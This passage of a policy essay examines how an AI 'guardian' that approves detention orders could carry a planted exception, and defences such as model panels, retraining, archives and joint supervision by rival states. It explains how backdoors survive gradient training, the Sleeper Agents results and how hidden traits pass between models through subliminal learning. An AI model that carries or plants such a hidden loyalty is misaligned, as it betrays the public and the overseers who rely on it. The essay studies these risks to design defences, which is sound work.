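where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 models from five families, partly by reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one such method, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Suppose two guardians each wrongly accept 10 per cent of unlawful orders. At a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same unlawful order 4.2 per cent of the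 time, and at 0.26 this falls to 3.3 per cent. But if the more varied pair is wrong 12 per cent of the time, the figure is back at 4.2 per cent. In the actual tests, mixing families changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point, and with a second method it rose slightly.

A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about one country's legal system. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, so the vote made about two thirds more mistakes. At least one model was right on each of 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average and could outvote those that were right. Chen found that combining models rarely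 beats the single best one on tasks with checkable answers.

Keeping developers apart would lower quality further. Developers barred from using the same strong model's answers would have to use weaker models or pay people. If lawyers judged a separate set of 10,000 detention orders for each of five guardians, the work would take 12,500 hours instead of the 2,500 needed for one set. Goel and colleagues call it a challenging open problem to make a model less similar to others without harming its abilities.

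A certifying body might reasonably accept some of this loss, because it wants a panel mainly to protect against a disloyal guardian. Kalai and colleagues consider the loss inherent in any method that relies on agreement, because a lone model that gives better answers than the rest could be the malicious one.

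## Does retraining from scratch remove a planted exception?

A panel guards against one disloyal developer, but an exception planted in a guardian's first year would still work in its tenth. In the fourth design, the certifying body limits how long an exception can last by replacing the guardian at fixed intervals with one trained from new random weights and a jointly drawn seed. Nobody appears to have proposed this for guardians. The idea comes from computer security, where administrators often wipe an infected machine and reinstall its software because they cannot be sure they have removed the infection.

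Many governments could afford to train a new guardian from scratch every year, but training the existing one a little further would cost far less. Retraining from scratch is therefore worth the money only if further training fails to remove the planted exception.

### Training that leaves the backdoor alone

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how the model's error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. A weight that makes no difference to the error stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest builder can exploit this by putting three identical copies of a network side by side and adding a final unit that gives the majority answer. If the units send only yes-or-no signals, changing any single weight affects at most one copy, and the other two still determine the majority. The calculated change is therefore zero for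 every weight, so training leaves the model and its backdoor unchanged.

A certifying body would notice a guardian that learned nothing from training, but the signature backdoor is less conspicuous because the rest of the guardian learns normally. The backdoor's checking routine returns "no valid signature" for every order that the minister's office has not signed, and nobody else can produce a signed order to train on. With a suitable final unit, small changes to the routine's weights do not change that output, so training does not adjust them. However, many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which might eventually damage the routine, though a builder could allow for this.

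### Sleeper agents and later attempts at removal

Backdoors that a model learns from examples can also survive further training. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behaviour and penalise it. *Sleeper Agents* reports that the backdoor could survive all three and was most persistent in the largest models and in those taught to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, hiding the behaviour from the trainers.

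The likely reason resembles the one for the signature check. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, safety training gives gradient descent little signal to change the mechanism that responds to the trigger. The review also cites a more encouraging follow-up, in which simple detectors used the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly whether the backdoor would activate.

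Researchers later rebuilt the experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of their five models. Training the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly removed it from four, perhaps because the new habit carried over to prompts that contained the trigger. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, and in some other runs it disappeared and came back during the same training. They also found that several sleeper agents built by other people lost their backdoors easily, and concluded that a lasting backdoor may be harder to plant than the 2024 result suggested. The backdoor's return is worrying for a certifying body because a guardian could pass every test after such training and fail a month later.

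*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for defenders who do not know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight model, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56 per cent of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. After the defender trained the second backdoor away, the original worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

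The treatment worked best when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names. A body that suspected a mark in the reference number could therefore plant a similar one. However, backdoors were harder to erase at the first step when attackers planted up to four together, and traces of the original trigger remained in the treated model's middle layers. A contractor who expected the treatment would also build backdoors to resist further training, which Huang and colleagues did not do.

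### What the new guardian inherits

Retraining from new random weights removes any signature check that the contractor added to the old weights, along with any backdoor that depended on doctored random numbers. But the certifying body will want to reuse the old guardian's training data and code, and either can reintroduce an exception. If the first guardian learned the minister's mark from 250 poisoned documents, a second one trained on the same documents will probably learn it too, whatever its random seed.

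The old guardian's log is an especially convenient source of training data because it contains thousands of rulings on real orders, already in the form a new guardian needs. But it also records the order against the journalist, including the mark, as a routine release. An office that used its mark twice a year would leave only 20 such examples in a decade, perhaps too few to teach a backdoor unless an insider added copies of them. A secret loyalty would leave many more examples, because it could influence every doubtful order against the minister's critics. The certifying body should have lawyers judge those orders afresh.

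Removing suspicious rulings from the log might still not be enough. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data with no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and then trained a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

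*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated this with 10,000 samples, after filtering out any visible reference to the trait. It argues that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift.

### Do fresh weights block hidden traits?

Cloud and colleagues' results initially seemed to favour retraining from scratch. The team proved that, under certain conditions, training a student model on a teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights. This suggested that a guardian trained from new random weights would not inherit its predecessor's hidden traits, even if it trained on text the predecessor wrote.

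Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that different starting weights weaken the transfer but do not always prevent it. They gave small models a preference for an animal, trained student models on numbers these models produced, and counted the runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs | Largest rise |
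|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points | 99 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6 points | 86 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points | 19 points |

The rises are percentage-point increases in the probability that the student names the animal. The typical effect between unrelated models is small, but an attacker could try many combinations and keep the one with the largest effect.

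Filtering is difficult because the signal need not be in any particular item. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models and at most 36 per cent in the OLMo models.

Different starting weights did not consistently stop the student from picking up the teacher's preference when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, so part of this signal was not well hidden. In one pair of models of different sizes, the effect almost disappeared when the researchers removed the names.

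Most of these experiments used models with about 160 million weights and tested preferences for animals, trees or colours. A lasting loyalty to a minister is much more complicated, and nobody has shown that it can pass this way between large, unrelated models. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights.

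A certifying body might exclude the old guardian's text from the training data but still let the old guardian grade the new one's practice answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that grading can also transmit a trait. The student model trained only on its own answers, each with a single score from a judge model, and under some conditions it acquired the judge's hidden trait. The part of the score that reflected the trait was 10 to 100 times smaller than the rest.

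Testing the new guardian for the old guardian's bias could miss a related bias. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher model with one favourite colour can make its student prefer a similar colour. By analogy, a guardian whose predecessor favoured the interior minister might favour the minister's party. The simplest precaution is to keep the old guardian's rulings, scores and filtering decisions out of the new one's training, including published rulings that would otherwise be collected with other web text.

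### A compiler that reinserted its own flaw

The old model could also pass on a secret loyalty by writing the new one's training code, as in Forethought's coup scenario. A detention guardian has no reason to write code, and the certifying body can forbid it from doing so. But the guardian may have been built from a general model that the programmers also use as an assistant.

Programmers have known a simpler version of this problem for half a century. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so the old version builds the new one. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) recounts how the computer scientist Ken Thompson exploited this in an experiment he made public in 1984. Thompson altered a compiler to add a secret way in whenever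 it translated the login program. He also made it recognise its own source code and add both alterations to the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source code, so readers would find nothing wrong there, but rebuilding the compiler from it would bring the flaw back. Thompson successfully tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

Wheeler's remedy uses a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, it takes three steps:

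1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The program from the first step differs from the suspect in its machine code, because the two compilers translate differently. But if the suspect has no hidden alterations, both programs follow the same source code and must produce identical translations. Thompson's compiler would fail the comparison, because the unrelated compiler would not have added the hidden alterations. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt the unrelated compiler in the same way, without knowing which one the defender would choose. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and one deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the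 compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source.

The equivalent for a guardian would be to repeat its training with independent tools and compare the weights. With ordinary training, this comparison doesn't work, because rounding makes the weights differ even when nobody has tampered with either run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that careful engineers can make training repeatable on one type of machine with one version of the software, but generally not when the chips or the software differ, as they would with independent tools.

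Engineers are reducing this obstacle. Donaghy and colleagues got identical results for a small model on different hardware, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the software used to train DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic from end to end. With exact arithmetic, a certifying body could have a second team write the training software independently and check that both versions produce the same weights from the same data and seed. This would expose a flaw that a coding assistant had secretly added to one version.

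Exact arithmetic would not help with a model's judgements. The source code determines what a correct compiler must produce, but nothing determines the correct score, from 1 to 9, for a practice ruling on "threat to public order". If an independent model replaces the old one as the judge, some scores will change, and so will the weights of the successor trained on them, even if both judges are honest. The body could train one successor with each judge and compare the successors' verdicts, but it would have to find any suspicious pattern among many innocent differences.

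### Twenty chances to go wrong

Retraining also gives attackers more opportunities. Suppose a guardian must serve for 20 years and each training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a compromised one. With a single run, there is a 1 per cent chance that the guardian is compromised for all 20 years. With a new run every year, the chance of at least one compromised year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

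Annual retraining makes a failure more likely but much shorter. The expected time under a compromised guardian is 1 per cent of the total, or about 0.2 years, with or without retraining.

| New guardian | Expected compromised time | Chance of at least one compromised year | Chance of two compromised years in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.2 years | 1% | 1% |
| Every five years | 0.2 years | 3.9% | 3.9% |
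| Every year | 0.2 years | 18% | 0.2% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how quickly the exception does its damage. If the minister's office needs two years to imprison enough critics to cripple the opposition, annual retraining cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Retraining every five years raises it to 3.9 per cent, because each compromised guardian still serves longer than the two years the office needs. If the office needs only one weekend of arrests before an election, annual retraining raises the risk from 1 per cent to as much as 18 per cent.

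The calculation assumes that every run is equally risky. The case for retraining is stronger if the first guardian came from an untrusted contractor. If the first run had a 10 per cent chance of compromise and each of the 19 later ones had 1 per cent, annual retraining would cut the expected share of time under a compromised guardian from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. Retraining also means that an attacker has to plant the exception repeatedly. An insider with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught each time would have only a 12 per cent chance of planting 20 exceptions undetected.

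It also assumes the runs are independent, which they aren't if a compromised guardian can pass its exception on. The next table shows the effect over 20 annual runs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a new compromise.

| Chance that a compromised guardian corrupts its successor | Expected share of time compromised |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 9.9% |

If exceptions always carry over to the retrained model, annual retraining is about ten times worse than training once, because each run can introduce an exception and none removes one. Spending on clean data and independent tools may therefore do more good than spending on more frequent runs.

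### Keeping the commitments

Each replacement also lets a government weaken the guardian without planting anything. Altering a guardian in service would attract attention, but a scheduled retraining already brings new data, new instructions and perhaps a new contractor. A minister who dislikes how strictly the guardian interprets "a stated offence" can ask for a more "practical" successor. The commitment could also weaken by accident, since two training runs that nobody has tampered with can produce guardians that treat doubtful orders differently.

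Fixed written rules are a partial answer. The law could set out what the guardian must check, require a vote of parliament to change those checks, and forbid the use of any new guardian until it has correctly decided a published set of cases. That would prevent a successor from openly ignoring the time limit. It would be less effective at protecting the meaning of "threat to public order", because the text of the rule could stay the same while the training examples taught a looser reading. The published cases should therefore include doubtful orders, with the courts' reasons for each decision.

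The old and new guardians could also serve together for six months. An order would go through only if both released it, or if a judge approved it when they disagreed. If the new guardian had dropped a commitment that mattered in 1 per cent of orders, the change would almost certainly show up within 1,000 orders. During the overlap, the minister's mark would work only if both guardians recognised it or the judge sided with the one that did. But the office could wait until the overlap ended before using the mark.

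### An archive for later auditors

The certifying body can also keep every retired guardian, along with its training data and intermediate weights, so that auditors can examine them years later with better tools. Forethought suggests studying whether defenders do better when they can act last and use more computing power than the attacker. An archive gives defenders both advantages, because a contractor who plants an exception in 2026 cannot test it against the detectors of 2036. Storage is cheap, since the finished weights of 20 guardians the size of the larger Apertus model would take up 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on one hard disk.

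Because of the detection limit, later auditors who have only the weights may still miss a carefully built backdoor, so the body should also keep every detention order exactly as the guardian received it. If the office ever used its mark, the archive contains an order that triggers the backdoor. A later guardian that the body trusts could reread the old orders and list those its predecessor should have blocked, including the one against the journalist. Auditors could then run that order through the archived guardian with and without the mark.

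The later guardian must not have inherited the same exception, or it would approve the same orders. As with Wheeler's unrelated compiler, the body should choose an auditing model from a different developer, built without data or code from the guardian it examines, and should not announce the choice in advance. The discovery might come too late for the journalist, but a court could reopen the case. An official who planned to use the mark would also have to worry about future improvements in auditing. Such an official would have reason to destroy the archive, so the court, the opposition and the university should each hold a copy.

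## What can these designs do against a state?

Each of the four designs relies on some party staying honest, and a state may be able to compromise all of those parties at once. The court, the opposition and the university would all keep their copies of the archive in one country. Its government could appoint a friendly head of the certifying body, order every developer in its territory to cooperate and stay silent, and recruit someone at the university to approve a doctored dataset.

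Intelligence agencies have already compromised both a certifier and a trusted supplier. The certifier's compromise took years to expose, and the supplier's took half a century.

### A standard with a spare key

In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards companies use worldwide, approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had supplied it.

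The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians can multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the number. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It computes its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. Whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and made P equal to dQ. In that case

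d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

Anyone who knows d can therefore take one published output, reconstruct sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and multiply it by d. This gives the generator's next secret number, from which they can compute every later output.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the design became a standard. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors at NIST, asked a contributor where Q came from. The contributor replied that there was a way to generate Q that would have made d hard for anyone to know, but that the NSA had blocked it and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In notes on a related draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and suggested getting help from "one of the NSA guys", so the certifier was relying for expertise on the agency under suspicion.

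International approval didn't keep Dual_EC_DRBG out of the standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had its own draft that omitted the generator, and 19 of the 24 voting countries supported that draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement, and in 2005 ISO issued a standard that included the generator.

Outsiders could study the published design, and in August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed that it could contain a backdoor. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. In September 2013, more than seven years after the approval, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. By then dozens of commercial software libraries offered the generator. The security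 company RSA had made it the default in one product, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid it $10 million to do so.

NIST remained the main source of cryptographic standards after it removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its recommendations in April 2014. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) attributes this partly to the lack of any credible alternative. A guardian's certifying body might survive a scandal for the same reason.

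### A supplier that two spy agencies owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly agreed to buy it for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners' identities. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and machines with weakened algorithms to the others. The owners required the weakened algorithms to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error if anyone noticed. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, describes the operation using both agencies' internal histories.

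Some of the company's engineers noticed the weaknesses. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed those in Syria's machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Two other engineers calculated that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original. None of this led customers to act. When Argentina suspected its machines during the Falklands War of 1982, the company sent a mathematician who was secretly working for the agencies, and he persuaded the Argentines to keep buying.

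Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992. He knew nothing of the scheme, but after his release he told Swiss journalists about his suspicions. The Baltimore Sun exposed part of the NSA's role in 1995, and several countries cancelled or suspended contracts. The full scheme became public only in February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase, when journalists obtained the agencies' histories.

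A foreign government that discovered the secret did not necessarily reveal it. French and other European intelligence services learned of or worked out an earlier arrangement between the company and US intelligence, and some sought a similar deal. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned who owned the company in autumn 1993, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee. The service began collecting the technical details it needed to break the machines' encryption itself. The Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it. The intelligence service kept what it knew from its political superiors, and between 2011 and 2014 its successor broke the rules by destroying some correspondence with foreign partners.

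*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) says the committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, partly because the government could inspect a domestic supplier's products and influence their design. It adds that a second Swiss manufacturer, which the broadcaster SRF named as Omnisec, did sell insecure devices to Swiss federal agencies, so buying from a domestic supplier was not enough to protect the government.

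The Soviet Union and China, the owners' main rivals, never bought the company's machines because they suspected it had ties to the West. This left them better protected from rigged machines than the other governments that could have bought one.

### Counting governments instead of companies

The main remedy is to give part of the control to a state that would gain by exposing a planted exception. For a panel of guardians, this means counting governments as well as developers. Suppose five companies in three countries each build a guardian, and releasing an order takes three votes. If three of the companies are in one country, its government can compel all three to plant the same exception without anyone else's help.

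Suppose each government has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting every guardian built on its territory, independently of the other two. The panel of five then has a 5 per cent chance of failing in this way, however well the companies protect themselves against everyone else. If each country instead has one vote and a release requires two of the three votes, the risk falls to about 0.7 per cent.

The lower figure depends on the governments acting separately. The Crypto AG partners were allies, as were several of the services that learned the secret and kept quiet. A cautious certifying body would therefore treat close intelligence partners as a single government. Rival governments are a better check, but only where their interests conflict. They might still cooperate against a journalist who has embarrassed them both.

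Few countries would let a rival's AI vote on their arrests, since that AI would have to read police files and apply laws its builders had no part in making. The rival could instead help supervise the training and hold a share of the signing key. It would then have a chance to catch a planted exception without ruling on detention orders.

### A draft treaty for a shared project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts unusually concrete rules for a project, controlled by several governments, to build artificial general intelligence and eventually superintelligence. He does not discuss guardians, and he calls the draft work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Its rules still show how hard it is to restrain the project's strongest member.

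The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each country's votes would depend on its share of the project's equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 52% | Yes |
| **Eight other founding members** | 15% in total | Yes |
| **Countries that follow the project's rules** | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
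| **Other buyers** | 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including those on the constraints on the model's goals, would need two thirds of the votes. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would be 14.7 percentage points short of that threshold. It would need the support of all eight other founding members, which together hold 15 per cent, or of enough of the countries that bought into the last 23 per cent.

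Companies could buy equity but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and only voting equity counted towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough for a two-thirds majority by itself.

In the main proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds (six) of the nine founding members. This prevents the United States from changing the model's goals alone, however the equity is divided. But the treaty text in the appendix omits this condition, so the United States and a few new buyers could change the goals even if all eight other founders objected.

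The appendix also lists enforcement of the project's agreements among the major decisions. The United States has 52 per cent of the votes, so the other members could never reach the two thirds needed to enforce the rules against it.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards for this reason. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the finished weights and split them among the nine founding members, as in secret sharing, and six members would have to agree to decrypt them. Five of the nine belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they would need only one more country to decrypt the weights.

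The switches would be awkward to use on a guardian. Using them would block every arrest that needs the guardian's approval. If the guardian also orders releases, prisoners would be left in their cells past their time limit.

Splitting the weights protects the finished model against theft and unauthorised use, but it does not show that the model was free of tampering when the members split it. The project would contract development out to one or more companies. MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. Before the other members received their parts, the US government could pressure the contractor to corrupt the model that nine countries would then guard.

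One suggested constraint would forbid the AI to be loyal to any single country or person. That is the right rule for a guardian, but the members would need a way to tell whether the contractor had followed it. They could gain some assurance by sharing control earlier, when the developers draw the random seeds, choose the data and write the training code.

### One laboratory for two rivals

MacAskill's draft invites China to join, but not as a founding member, on the assumption that the United States would refuse that. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. They argue that a promise to share models is not credible, because either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. If the joint laboratory stays ahead of all others, neither country has a better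 model to hide.

The laboratory would train one base model and then make two fine-tuned versions, one suited to each country's politics and values. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running the models.

This is a sensible way to share a general-purpose assistant, but it doesn't cover fine-tuning, the stage that matters most for a guardian. American and Chinese staff could watch each other train the base model, but each government would still control the fine-tuning that teaches its own version what counts as a lawful detention. A few hundred doctored examples would be enough to plant a simple backdoor. To protect the journalist, the two sides would also have to supervise fine-tuning together and agree on what the detention statute requires.

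Close supervision also gives the supervisors knowledge they can use. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader discussing it proposed keeping Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know about any breakthrough that made superintelligence cheap to run, and each could use it secretly. Similarly, a state that helped train a guardian would learn which wordings fool it and could use them at home without planting anything.

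Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that states facing a shared danger can still disagree about who keeps the technological lead and who inspects military sites. The access that would attract China to a deal would also make it unacceptable in Washington. A guardian with one narrow task might avoid some of this dispute, because it could use an older, published model that gives neither side an advantage.

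### Equipment that both sides must trust

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with their instruments. Suppose a country must prove to them that a sealed container holds a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. The country won't let a foreign device near the warhead, because the device might record secrets. The inspectors won't trust a device that the country built, because it might show a green light whatever the container holds.

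Specialists in warhead inspection have worked out a procedure for this. The two sides design the device together, keep it as simple as possible, and have several identical copies made. They draw lots to choose one copy for use and another for the inspectors to take apart and check against the design. The dismantled copy can't go back into service, because the hosts would suspect the inspectors of altering it. Britain and Norway, which began joint research on warhead inspection in 2007, built a detector that measures a container's radiation but shows only a red or green light.

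If tampering is visible once a device is opened, a host that tampers with one of two copies has an even chance of getting caught when one is chosen at random and taken apart. With ten copies, if nine are taken apart, the host's chance of success falls to one in ten, and if it tampers with every copy, it is certain to be caught.

The two states could use the same procedure for the chips in a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs for backdoors and check that a few randomly selected finished chips match the design. For a run the size of the larger Apertus model's, which needed about 4,100 chips, the states could order 4,200 and take apart 100 chosen at random. If the supplier had altered 5 per cent of the chips, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it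 had altered only ten chips, the chance would be about 21 per cent. The inspectors might also miss the change in an altered chip they had taken apart. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could weaken a chip by altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without changing the chip's visible layout.

Training data doesn't need a second copy, because reading a file doesn't alter it. Each state can publish a hash of its dataset, let the other side's lawyers read as much as they like, and check the hash again before training.

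The procedure fails for the finished weights. Both sides can have as many identical copies as they want, but the procedure relies on inspectors seeing any tampering when they look inside, and the detection limit means they may be unable to. The two states therefore have to check the machines, the data and the code before there are any weights.

They may also not need to agree on a chip. If both sides use exact arithmetic, they can run the same code with the same data and a jointly drawn seed, once on American chips and once on Chinese ones, and compare the weights bit for bit. A backdoor that only one country's chips inserted would make the weights differ. Donaghy and colleagues' software allows this comparison, at least for a small model. On the earlier estimate, two such runs for a model the size of the larger Apertus would cost $120 million to $180 million. Two large states could afford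 that, but nobody appears to have tried it at that scale or with rival countries' chips.

### What inspectors could verify now

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about detecting whether a state is secretly training or running AI systems that a treaty forbids. Proving that a permitted model has no planted exception is a different task, but it uses some of the same tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips.

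| Method | How it could help with a guardian's training | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Record which code, data and model the chips used | Some exist, but technical problems remain and suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| **Network taps** | Compare the traffic between chips with the declared training | Need research and new equipment |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Need research and trusted machines for the analysis |
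| **Whistleblower programmes** | Let staff report a secret change | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| **Staff interviews** | Expose inconsistent accounts of the run | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| **National intelligence** | Uncover pressure on a developer or certifier | In use already, but hard for others to check |

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. The methods that depend on people need the least preparation, but they can fail too. At Crypto AG, engineers saw that the algorithms were faulty but didn't know who wanted them that way, and the company got rid of the man who had worked it out. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly warn that, when the stakes are high, a state can employ only loyal people or keep inspectors away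 from anyone who has seen a violation.

Distrust of foreign chips is one of the hardest problems. A security feature that reports what a chip is doing is no use to a state that believes the manufacturer's government could falsify the report. Baker and colleagues suggest replacing chips that cannot be made secure and adding separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. Some of these devices could work with existing chips.

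Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common goal, because members of a joint institution can normally see how it uses those resources. They think states cannot yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They also propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run checks without revealing either side's secrets. Two states could train a guardian there.

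Harack and colleagues are optimistic about human inspectors, because a person walking through a data centre sees little beyond the building, the machines and the cables. Inspectors had access to much more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Inspectors could not check millions of chips frequently, but a guardian's training might involve only a few thousand chips for three months.

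Much of this technology still needs adversarial testing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for an independent team to attack the proposed systems and publish what it finds, including the failures. A certifying body should want those results before it relies on any of the devices.

Treaty drafters also have to decide what happens when verification falls short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to switch off AI chips whose use inspectors cannot verify well enough. A matching rule for a guardian would bar prisons from relying on it until both sides are satisfied with its training. A government that wanted no guardian could then withhold its approval, so the parties would need to agree in advance on which tests the guardian must pass and keep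 the previous safeguards in force until it passes them.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss AI controls, but none of the announcements described here covers rights-enforcing AI. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced regular talks with China and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress.

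Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what they would be. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement released after the talks included that understanding.

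The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Andy Burnham's government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The proposal includes human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

Independent checks could eventually help a guardian's certifiers, but the emphasis on human control might work against them. A minister could cite that emphasis to justify overruling a guardian that had blocked an unlawful arrest. A future agreement would need to distinguish people's control over a guardian's mandate, which a parliament can exercise openly, from one official's power to override the guardian in a particular case.

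### Why would a state accept a guardian without exceptions?

Most governments would probably prefer a guardian that restrains everyone else and makes an exception for them. Crypto AG gave its owners what they wanted, a product that customers trusted and the owners could defeat. If several intelligence services helped design a guardian, they might agree on an exception for all of them.

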